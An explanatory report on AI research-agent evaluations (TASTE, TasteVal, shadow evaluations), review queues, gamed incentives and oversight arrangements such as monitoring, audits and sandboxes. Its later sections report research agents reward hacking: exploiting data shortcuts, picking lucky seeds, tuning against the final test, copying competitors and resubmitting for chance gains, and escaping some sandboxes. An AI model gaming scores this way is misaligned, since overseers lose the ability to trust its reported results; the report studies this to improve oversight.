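If a model could judge research as well as an experienced person, it could do much of this reviewing cheaply. Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE* in August 2026 as the first benchmark, or standard test, of how well models evaluate proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, worked out what questions might have led to each one, and wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 of the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and could revise their scores.

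The researchers disagreed so much at first that their preferences were nearly useless for establishing which proposal was better. Baig and colleagues found that one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone outside that researcher's pair 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion raised agreement only where researchers said they were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49%.

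The recorded discussions explain some of this disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second look can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise, and in another 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Longer discussion may not settle these last two kinds of disagreement.

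To keep only the clearer cases, the benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so each proposal was limited to at most ten pairs. The final set has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimated how well a person would do by using scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher whose preference served as the answer. These scores matched that preference 77% of the time. A more common comparison, limited to pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

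The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Each model's margin of error is roughly ten percentage points, so this score is only narrowly better than chance. The other models' scores were close enough to 50% to be consistent with guessing. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest.

Some errors were systematic. Changing which proposal came first moved models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

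Baig and colleagues showed the proposals in both orders throughout and averaged the answers, which largely removes the first of these errors. Averaging doesn't remove the second, because every copy of the model has the same bias. Adding examples of researchers' choices didn't reliably fix it either, since the models often used the examples to learn which techniques a particular researcher liked.

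On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models had used little text and no web search. Both the researchers and the models might judge proposals better with more effort.

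Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the top models on general agent tests, yet Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE. With so few pairs, their low scores may be partly due to luck.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger comparison, also found models behind researchers. Agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the study compared with the field's 2026 papers. The agents often found the directions that researchers went on to pursue but were much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers used. Judging proposals against published papers penalises good ideas that nobody has tried yet, and Boudreau and colleagues' experiment suggests that scientific communities undervalue some of those.

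### Why the same models can choose experiments well

The findings are very different when models choose experiments and see the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempt to reach the same score.

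Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure skill at choosing experiments separately from programming skill. The model being tested decided what to try and interpreted the results, but could not write or run experiment code. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments on a single graphics processor and reported back. The 24 human experts worked through the same coding agent, with the same limits of 40 hours of processor time and 120 hours overall. They could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results.

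The score is a compute multiplier. If an expert takes 40 processor hours to reach a result and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly for the expert's pay.

The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so models have recently improved mostly by reaching good results sooner.

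Even if Opus 5.5 has better judgement than the models that Baig and colleagues tested, that can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because Claude Opus 5 took both tests. It scored near chance at choosing between proposals, but its multiplier was about 1.1, roughly level with the best experts, on the four TasteVal problems for which Jaffe and Sherburn give a separate figure.

The main difference is probably feedback. In TasteVal, a researcher that chooses a bad experiment gets a poor score within hours and can try something else. In TASTE, the model makes one choice and never learns how either proposal would have turned out. If a reviewer picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time, a company that can try only one idea will get the better one 60% of the time. If the company can try both and measure the results accurately, it will always find the better one, and the reviewer's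 judgement will affect only how soon it does.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four of the problems. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, since the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, hiding this one piece of information cut both multipliers by more than half.

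The two tests also have different answer keys. TasteVal uses measured results, while TASTE uses researchers' preferences about projects that nobody has carried out, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could occasionally be right. TasteVal also gives every participant the problem, so it doesn't test whether they can pick one worth solving, which is much of what a proposal reviewer has to judge.

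Even with feedback, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely than the strongest experts to mistake luck for progress. Those experts began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. A reviewer can ask for repeated runs without knowing much about the method.

The models also won without original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no component new to the literature. The experts produced none either. Most of the experts' submissions combined known methods, as did most submissions from the more efficient model runs. A reviewer who demanded originality would have rejected nearly everything from both groups.

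### Agents whose reviewers were right

Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents perform when they have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In their method, called a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's attempt as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

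The experiment used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about how the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables of data, no longer resembles what it was built to handle. In both cases, the agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a model tools and keeps it working. Each run had $3,000 for model use, more money for graphics processors, and six days, including a one-day extension.

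The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but the researchers rejected both papers.

| Authors' score | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
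| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The problems arose later, and Kirgis and colleagues identified five causes in the logs.

The agents had poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable paper needs. They tested ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and treated a weak result as proof that an idea was wrong. For example, the TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed there.

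The agents were also uncreative when a study design failed. They mostly chose a smaller claim, where a researcher might have built a stronger test of the same idea or asked the question differently. David Africa, one of the authors who graded the personas paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The agents rarely started over. The TabPFN agent had ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, and with more than a hundred hours left, it settled on writing a paper about why the task could not be done. It could have started a fresh copy of itself without knowledge of the failed attempts. Agents in both runs used such copies for other jobs, but hardly ever to make a new attempt.

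Both agents managed time and money badly. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and had been told to use what remained. One declared its paper complete hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions as the days passed. Both papers were over the page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. The rules also required 48 hours of exploration before any writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

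*rTaste* (2026), a study of agents' judgement early in a project, includes a stricter test of evidence that would have helped with the first of these failures. Under its grading instructions, a result counts against a hypothesis only if the experiment could have detected the effect and the result rules out any effect large enough to matter. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. By that standard, most of the ideas that the TabPFN agent dropped on its first day were probably still open.

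Each agent could send its paper to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the finished document and a NeurIPS review form. Over fifteen rounds, the subagent never recommended acceptance. Its last reviews identified many of the same faults as the human experts, including the hand-picked data and the general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals.

The agents sometimes ran extra experiments requested in reviews, and one of these overturned the personas paper's main claim. But when the criticism was about the basic design, they narrowed their claims and added caveats. This made the text accurate, but the study was still not worth publishing. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

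The reviews contributed to this by listing the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Most also gave a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear rejection, which may have made another round of small revisions look sufficient. Fujimura's agent, described earlier, responded similarly to a critic's advice, changing its measurements but keeping the same question.

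Kirgis and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether models are already good reviewers, even if they are poor researchers. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A better test would also include papers that experts had accepted.

Other reasons for caution are that the study covers two papers, the graders knew an AI had written them, and some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. But twelve collaborators who made forecasts beforehand gave a median chance of only 30% that a paper would earn even a weak acceptance, so the outcome did not surprise most of them.

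Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's agent program. The model found better data than Opus 4.8 had, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose. Nearly all the other problems recurred.

Stronger models have come out since the August results from Kirgis and colleagues, so those results should not be read as a limit on what agents can do in December. The team planned further runs with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and with more use of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six of the newest models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. That test covers professional work at one research group and doesn't show whether the same models would now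 pass a shadow evaluation.

The easiest improvement for an overseer to make is to change who acts on the review. The agent that wrote a paper is a poor judge of whether its basic idea has failed, much like the manager of a company with only one drug. After two consecutive rejections for the same basic fault, the system could automatically bring in a person, or a new agent that has the question and the data but not the draft. The overseer would then read a paragraph about that fault, which takes far less time than reading the paper.

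### The queue for a reviewer's time

Reviewers' time matters more as agents produce more. Suppose a team can complete an average of ten reviews a day, and requests arrive at random times and take varying amounts of work. In the simplest model of a queue, with capacity for $\mu$ reviews a day and $\lambda$ arrivals, the average time from request to answer is:

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The average number of requests waiting or under review is $\lambda W$.

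| Requests a day | Average days to an answer | Requests in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 99 |

The queue grows without limit when requests average ten a day, even if the team can review ten a day on average. This happens because reviewers run out of work on quiet days and can't save that time for busy ones.

It is a mistake to keep reviewers fully occupied, as managers often try to do with expensive staff. Going from eight requests a day to 9.5 gets 19% more work reviewed but makes everyone wait four times as long. Even a team working at half its capacity would reach its limit in about a month if requests doubled every month, as the use of coding agents at OpenAI recently did.

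If a project needs two approvals, the team reaches its limit with fewer projects. If one project in five is good, the first of the reviewers described at the start of this section passes 38% of projects. Each of those needs a second review, so a project takes 1.38 reviews on average. Eight projects a day then require about eleven reviews, and the team that used to answer in half a day never catches up.

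Overloaded reviewers can also rush. A reviewer who does ten reviews in an eight-hour day has only 48 minutes for each. Cutting that to 30 would raise capacity to 16 a day and eliminate the queue, but reviewers would probably miss more, and Criscuolo and colleagues' findings on busy panels suggest they would also become less willing to back unfamiliar ideas. Managers can see the delay, but a drop in review quality may not show up for months.

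An automatic reviewer can shorten the queue without this drawback if it handles only part of the work. If it sends back a fifth of the 9.5 daily requests for obvious faults, 7.6 remain, and the average wait falls from two days to about 0.4. It should send work back only for faults that the agent can verify and fix without help, such as a missing repeat run, a claim with no experiment behind it or a paper over the page limit. Agents could appeal to a person, as long as appeals remain rare.

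Code is the easiest case because a bug is usually a matter of fact, and a reviewer can often prove it exists by running the program. Anthropic looked back at bugs that had caused incidents at the company and found that automated review would have caught about a third of them. All of those bugs had got past the existing checks, so automated review would have caught bugs that those checks missed. Catching a third of all bugs would be weaker evidence that the reviewer was useful, since people might have caught most of those anyway.

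The other two thirds would still have got through, so a clean automated review is not enough for a change that could cause a serious incident. The tool's value also depends on how many false alarms it raises. Engineers will check every flag if there is one real bug for every two harmless lines of code, but if there is one for every fifty, they will soon stop reading the reviews, even though the company still has them on record.

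## Targets and scores that can be gamed

Reviewers run out of time, so a company may prefer to set a target, let its researchers or agents choose how to reach it, and look only at the result. But most measures cover only part of what a company wants from research, so managing by results provides less accountability than it seems to.

### How rewarding one part of a job harms the rest

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured part gives the employee a reason to spend more time and energy on it, which leaves less for the rest of the job.

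Suppose a researcher spends some of his day raising a benchmark score and some of it checking that the improvements are real. His manager sees only the score. The firm needs both kinds of work, so suppose his day is worth the hours spent on the score multiplied by the hours spent checking. Without a bonus, he spends four hours on each. Each increase in the bonus leads him to spend two more hours on the score and one hour less on checking.

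| Bonus | Hours on the score | Hours checking | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Small | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Large | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Very large | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the worker works longer and still does most of his checking, but a very large one makes his work worthless. The manager can't see when the bonus has become too large, because the score keeps rising as the bonus grows.

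If the researcher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each extra hour of measured work is:

$$\alpha = B_1 - d\,B_2$$

Here $B_1$ is what another hour of measured work is worth to the firm, $B_2$ is what another hour of unmeasured work is worth, and $d$ is the number of unmeasured hours the firm loses for each measured hour it gains. In the example, $d$ is 0.5. When the researcher spends four hours on each task, another hour of either is worth 4, so the formula gives 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, and some bonus is worth paying. At eight measured hours and two unmeasured hours, it gives 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −2, so the bonus is already too high. The best bonus is lower still if the measure is noisy and the researcher dislikes pay that depends on luck.

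In the extreme case, every hour added to the measured task is taken from the unmeasured one, and the firm gets nothing of value unless both are done. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the firm should then pay a fixed wage with no bonus, provided people will do some work without one.

They also suggested redesigning jobs instead of changing pay. If one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, the firm can reward the first strongly without harming the second's work. A company could likewise have one agent raise the score and another, with nothing to gain from a high score, test whether the improvement is real. Agents earn no wages, but an instruction to get the highest possible score can affect their work in much the same way as a strong reward, and their time and computing budgets are limited too.

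### AstraZeneca's count of drug candidates

The drug company AstraZeneca used to judge research teams by how many compounds they had in testing. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) describes a review by the company's own scientists of its projects from 2005 to 2010. Teams had often advanced any candidate that met minimal standards of evidence. Compared with the rest of the industry, unusually many of AstraZeneca's drugs passed Phase I trials, and a disproportionate number then failed in Phase II. A drug can pass Phase I's safety tests even if it acts on the wrong part of the body's chemistry to treat the disease.

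In 40% of the projects that ended because the drug didn't work, the team lacked either data clearly linking the drug's target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. Where the target had a known genetic link to the disease, only 27% of Phase II projects failed. Some of these figures depend on teams' own accounts of their projects, and people may remember having had less confidence in a project once it has failed.

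The easiest way to raise the count was to add back-up molecules, which replace the main candidate if it fails. Many were slight variations on that candidate. One project had seven, and they all failed because of the same toxicology finding. Mene Pangalos, who joined AstraZeneca in 2010 and later ran its early research, said about half of the molecules in development had been back-ups, according to pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*. He said the company was among the industry's leaders in candidates entering trials in 2010, but among the worst in drugs launched.

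In 2011, AstraZeneca began to revise its research strategy around five criteria. AstraZeneca (2021) describes them roughly as follows:

- **Right target:** it has a strong link to the disease.
- **Right tissue:** the drug reaches the intended tissue and has the right effect there.
- **Right safety:** the team has established safety as far as possible before trials in people.
- **Right patient:** the trial focuses on the people likely to benefit most.
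- **Right commercial potential:** enough patients need something better than existing treatments.

The company published its review in 2014, too early to show whether the change had worked. A 2018 follow-up reported that the share of drug candidates getting from nomination to the end of Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. AstraZeneca still used the same figures in its January 2021 brochure.

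The old target very probably did harm, since seven back-ups with the same flaw are of little use. It is much harder to say how much of the later improvement came from replacing it. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 contribution to a debate about why drugs fail, points out that AstraZeneca changed many things at once, including how it chose targets, selected patients and assessed safety. The rest of the industry was improving too. *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 50,000 drug projects and found lower failure rates for trial phases that began in 2010–2013 than in the previous decade, although the fall was not statistically significant in Phase III. AstraZeneca had also started from an unusually bad period, so some recovery was to be expected anyway.

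A success rate can also mislead. A company that gets four drugs from 100 candidates has a 4% success rate, and one that gets four from 21 has a 19% rate, but patients get four new drugs either way. The second company saves the cost of 79 candidates, which is a real gain but smaller than it looks from the percentages. By 2014, AstraZeneca's early portfolio was much smaller than in 2011.

Managers who reward a high success rate may also get fewer risky projects. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) noted that AstraZeneca's figures covered well-established targets and conventional kinds of drugs, and suggested that novel biology would be a better test. The company had dropped one unusual drug, the cancer treatment olaparib, before its scientists found that it could help patients with a particular mutation and insisted on reviving it.

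The improvement is still more convincing than an increase in the number of candidates would have been, because finishing Phase III is much closer to what the company wants. Krol also reports that by 2014 fewer drugs were passing Phase I while more were passing Phase II. A manager watching only the Phase I figure would have thought research was getting worse.

### Agents that raised the score and little else

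Research agents can also engage in reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score's designers wanted to measure. In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues found that agents sometimes got high scores by using patterns in the data that happened to go with correct answers but had nothing to do with learning from the weaker teacher.

Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent this. In the coding data, for example, they made correct and incorrect solutions equally common at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess from difficulty alone. But the agents found other patterns, and they found so many ways around the problem in mathematics and coding that the researchers used only the chat data for the main search and kept the mathematics and coding data for testing finished ideas.

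Other agents relied on luck. A number called a seed determines the random choices made in training a model, such as the order of the examples, so the same method scores slightly differently with each seed. Some agents tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score, and used it to train the next model.

The formula for the best of several independent ideas, given in the discussion of portfolios, also shows how much luck can raise a best score. Suppose a method's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Its best score will be about 0.76 after 20 runs and 0.78 after 100, with no change to the method. The same bias affects an honest search through many methods, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Rerunning the winner with new seeds removes most of the bias, as long as the new score counts even if it is lower.

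None of the researchers had predicted the hacks. When they patched the environment, agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any limit loose enough to be practical, agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same hacks. An overseer should therefore not count on being able to list every forbidden trick in advance.

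The risk of gaming depends heavily on the task. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models cheated without being told to in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research-pipeline tasks and 2.9% of attempts at narrow ones.

### A run that looked fine

A researcher can miss gaming even after looking at a run. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, gives teams of four to six Claude agents a task and a score. Over about 16 hours, a team submits a couple of hundred results to a shared leaderboard. In one run, the agents had to teach a model sets of invented associations, such as a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together, without making the model less coherent. The score improved steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

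The team then copied an agent's conversation at various points, asked each copy what it was working on, and had another model judge how closely the answer matched the researcher's intentions. Low marks led the team to three problems. One agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor's. Another had stopped using the practice test and was tuning against the one meant for final scoring. A third had decided that the differences in scores were mostly noise, and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row to see whether one would score higher by chance.

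These agents did not ruin the run, and the researcher's overall impression may have been about right. But that impression and a rising score weren't enough to show what individual agents were doing. Asking the agents was surprisingly useful, but the logs are stronger evidence because an agent could lie.

The most successful run the team described had a faulty score. The agents had to train a behaviour into a model so firmly that later training would not remove it, and they reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then made harder tests for themselves and used them to improve their methods. A second run went much the same way. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument, since the agents did more of the unmeasured work once the measured part offered no further reward. Two runs on one task are not enough evidence to recommend faulty scores in general.

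A third task was to gather evidence for an essay, which an AI judge scored. After about 150 submissions, the essay had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The researchers asked for real research, but the agents prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score. In a rerun, an agent that restarted without its earlier conversation began collecting new data, then went back to chasing the score when it lost first place. The researcher had dismissed the whole rerun as worthless and so overlooked some real work.

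The essay task may have encouraged this behaviour, because the agents had to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance. Still, to change what agents are doing, an overseer should probably change the score or the original instructions, because a reminder about good science has to compete with both.

### Keeping the test away from the agents

The first precaution is to keep the scoring where agents can't alter it. In the weak-to-strong study, a separate server stopped agents from reading or editing the correct answers, but each score it returned still revealed a little about those answers. With unlimited submissions, agents can use this information to gradually fit their work to the test.

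A held-out test uses data or tasks that the researcher could not see or tune against. It catches methods that work only on the data used to develop them, but it can miss a shortcut that also works on the held-out data. Wen and colleagues tested their mathematics and coding methods on questions that were harder or came from different competitions, and methods that exploited patterns in the data often passed. They therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

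They tested the two methods mentioned earlier in this way, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. One method worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other only on mathematics. The failure on coding was useful because it showed that the second method relied heavily on the larger model's own first guesses, which were much worse for code.

### Ten failures and many tests

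*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used more of these precautions. For each of ten common failures in AI models, such as deception, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

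$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ numbers together and takes the $n$th root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. This is a practical answer to Holmström and Milgrom's problem for the parts that are measured, because an agent gains little by neglecting one of them, but it doesn't discourage neglect of unmeasured parts.

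Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system froze the paper, so the agent could not invent a new explanation after seeing the result. Another copy of Claude checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules, such as the ban on using test data.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues withheld one more benchmark from the agents. The next table gives the share of the gap that the best method closed on the benchmarks the agents worked on, the kind of test withheld, and the size of a larger model on which the researchers tried a leading method.

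| Failure | Gap closed | Withheld test | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Games in which points conflict with ethics | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | Agents using tools | 2× |
| Giving in to disguised harmful requests | 67% | A different kind of disguise | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories with new occupations | 2× |
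| Privacy violation | 57% | A different privacy law | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Agreeing with users' mistakes | 26% | Repeated pressure from the user | 2× |

The top method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains also held when Chen and colleagues trained the larger models. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Assembling several different measures therefore seems worthwhile, even if agents can find shortcuts in each one.

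The withheld tests for power seeking and privacy were less demanding than the others because they came from benchmarks that the agents were already working on, so some of the same shortcuts could work on them. Chen and colleagues also used the withheld results to choose which of the leading methods to try on larger models, so a good score on the withheld benchmark was no longer independent evidence for those methods.

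For this reason, they also tested the models with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents new situations and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. Nobody had used the Petri results to choose a method. The agents' methods did better than no training on almost every type of failure and conversation length, at both model sizes. This is good evidence that the methods changed the models' behaviour beyond the benchmarks, although the auditor and the judge were the same AI model and may have shared blind spots.

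The agents still tried to cheat. In an earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues report that a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same model hoping for a better score. Only one flagged method ranked in the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The monitor was also a Claude model, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating it could recognise. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

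Even when the agents didn't cheat, their search produced methods that weakened models in ways the score didn't reflect. The rules excluded any method that clearly harmed a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Yet all ten of the best methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method that closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

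These methods passed the check because it used only 200 questions for each of those two skills, too few to reliably catch drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Using four times as many questions would roughly halve that threshold. Any one of the drops in following instructions might have been noise, but noise alone would probably have raised some of the ten scores. Chen and colleagues first wrote that the methods preserved general capability, then changed this to "largely" preserved in the final version.

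Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck. Starting agents from the researchers' ideas made no clear difference. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no clear difference either, so this study supports assigning directions less strongly than the weak-to-strong study did. The results may differ because the researchers' ideas were specific, while the earlier study's directions were deliberately vague.

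### What a better score costs

Building good measures takes human work. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before accepting each benchmark, and had to choose models that performed neither too well nor too badly on it. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in this kind of research to become designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting, which means fitting a method so closely to one test that it fails elsewhere. A company that stops approving individual experiments will need to use some of the time it saves to build and replace tests.

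A test also becomes less reliable each time someone uses it to choose between methods, because the winner's score is partly luck, like the score of an agent's best seed. A company can use one held-out test to choose a winner, but it needs another to estimate how good the winner is. It should keep at least one dataset unused until it is about to spend a lot of money on a method, and treat that dataset as used up afterwards.

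For open-ended research, there may be no good measure to withhold. Counting experiments, papers or approved ideas would repeat AstraZeneca's mistake, and agents can produce all three much faster than a drug company can produce back-up molecules. Holmström and Milgrom's argument supports weak rewards in such cases. This could mean telling an agent the purpose of the work and that the score is only a rough guide, with no leaderboard and no instruction to maximise anything. Someone has to read at least some of the agent's work, because the score alone can't show whether it pursued that purpose.

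## Limits, monitoring and interruption instead of prior approval

Reviewing an agent's work after it has finished is too late if the agent has already deleted a dataset or spoiled a month-long training run. A company could prevent more of this damage by making agents ask before every step, but this would make them much slower. The company can also set limits in advance, or monitor the agents' work and stop it when something looks wrong.

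### Four points at which a person can act

| Arrangement | When a person acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before each step | A coding agent asks before it runs a command |
| Fixed limits | Before the work starts | An agent does what it likes inside a sandbox until its budget runs out |
| Monitoring with interruption | During the work, if something looks wrong | An alarm goes off and a team pauses a training run |
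| Audit | After the work | A reviewer reads the records of finished sessions |

OpenAI has used the last three on its own agents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxing models during research and monitoring them closely once staff start using them. The company's audits date back to at least March 2026, when IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* reported that an AI model was reviewing coding sessions after they ended and sending suspicious ones to people.

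*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case of interruption. Staff were trying out a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Prior approval might well have missed these failures, because no reviewer could have listed them beforehand.

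The management scholar Robert Simons described similar choices for firms in *Control in an Age of Empowerment* (1995). In a boundary system, managers tell employees what they must not do and leave the rest to them. In a diagnostic system, results are compared with preset goals so that managers can spend their time on the exceptions. In his terms, fixed limits on an agent are boundary systems, while monitoring and audits are mostly diagnostic systems.

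Simons compared boundaries to the brakes on a car, which make it possible to drive fast. He thought firms with demanding targets needed boundaries most. One of his examples was the American retailer Sears, whose car workshops had recommended unnecessary repairs to customers.

His boundaries were rules, which an employee could break. A sandbox can make some forbidden actions impossible, so nobody has to rely on the agent's good intentions to prevent them. But this works only if the sandbox has no holes, and agents have found some.

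### When prior approval is worth its cost

A company should require approval beforehand when the loss that a review can be expected to prevent is larger than the cost of the review and the delay:

$$h \times L \times d > c + w$$

Here $h$ is the chance that a step does harm, $L$ is the loss if it does, $d$ is the chance that the reviewer catches the problem, $c$ is the cost of the reviewer's time, and $w$ is the cost of waiting.

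Suppose a step has a 2% chance of causing harm and a reviewer catches 60% of harmful steps. If the harm would cost $50,000, the review is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $50,000, or $600. If the harm would cost $200, the review is worth $2.40, which pays for about a minute and a half of a researcher's time at $100 an hour.

Waiting for approval can cost more than the review itself. Suppose a review takes half an hour of the reviewer's time, which costs $50, and each hour of waiting costs $50 in lost work. The total is $100 if the answer comes after one hour and $850 if it comes after sixteen hours overnight.

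| Possible loss | Value of the review | Worthwhile if the answer takes an hour? | Worthwhile if it takes until morning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2.40 | No | No |
| $50,000 | $600 | Yes | No |
| $1,000,000 | $12,000 | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, reviewing the same step can be worthwhile or not, depending on whether a reviewer is at work and how long the queue is. If the agent has other work to do in the meantime, waiting wastes much less time and the review becomes worthwhile again.

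The rule leaves out the cost of false rejections. If a reviewer wrongly stops 5% of harmless steps, each worth $1,000, reviewing costs another $49 per step on average. For most small experiments, that cost alone is more than the review is worth.

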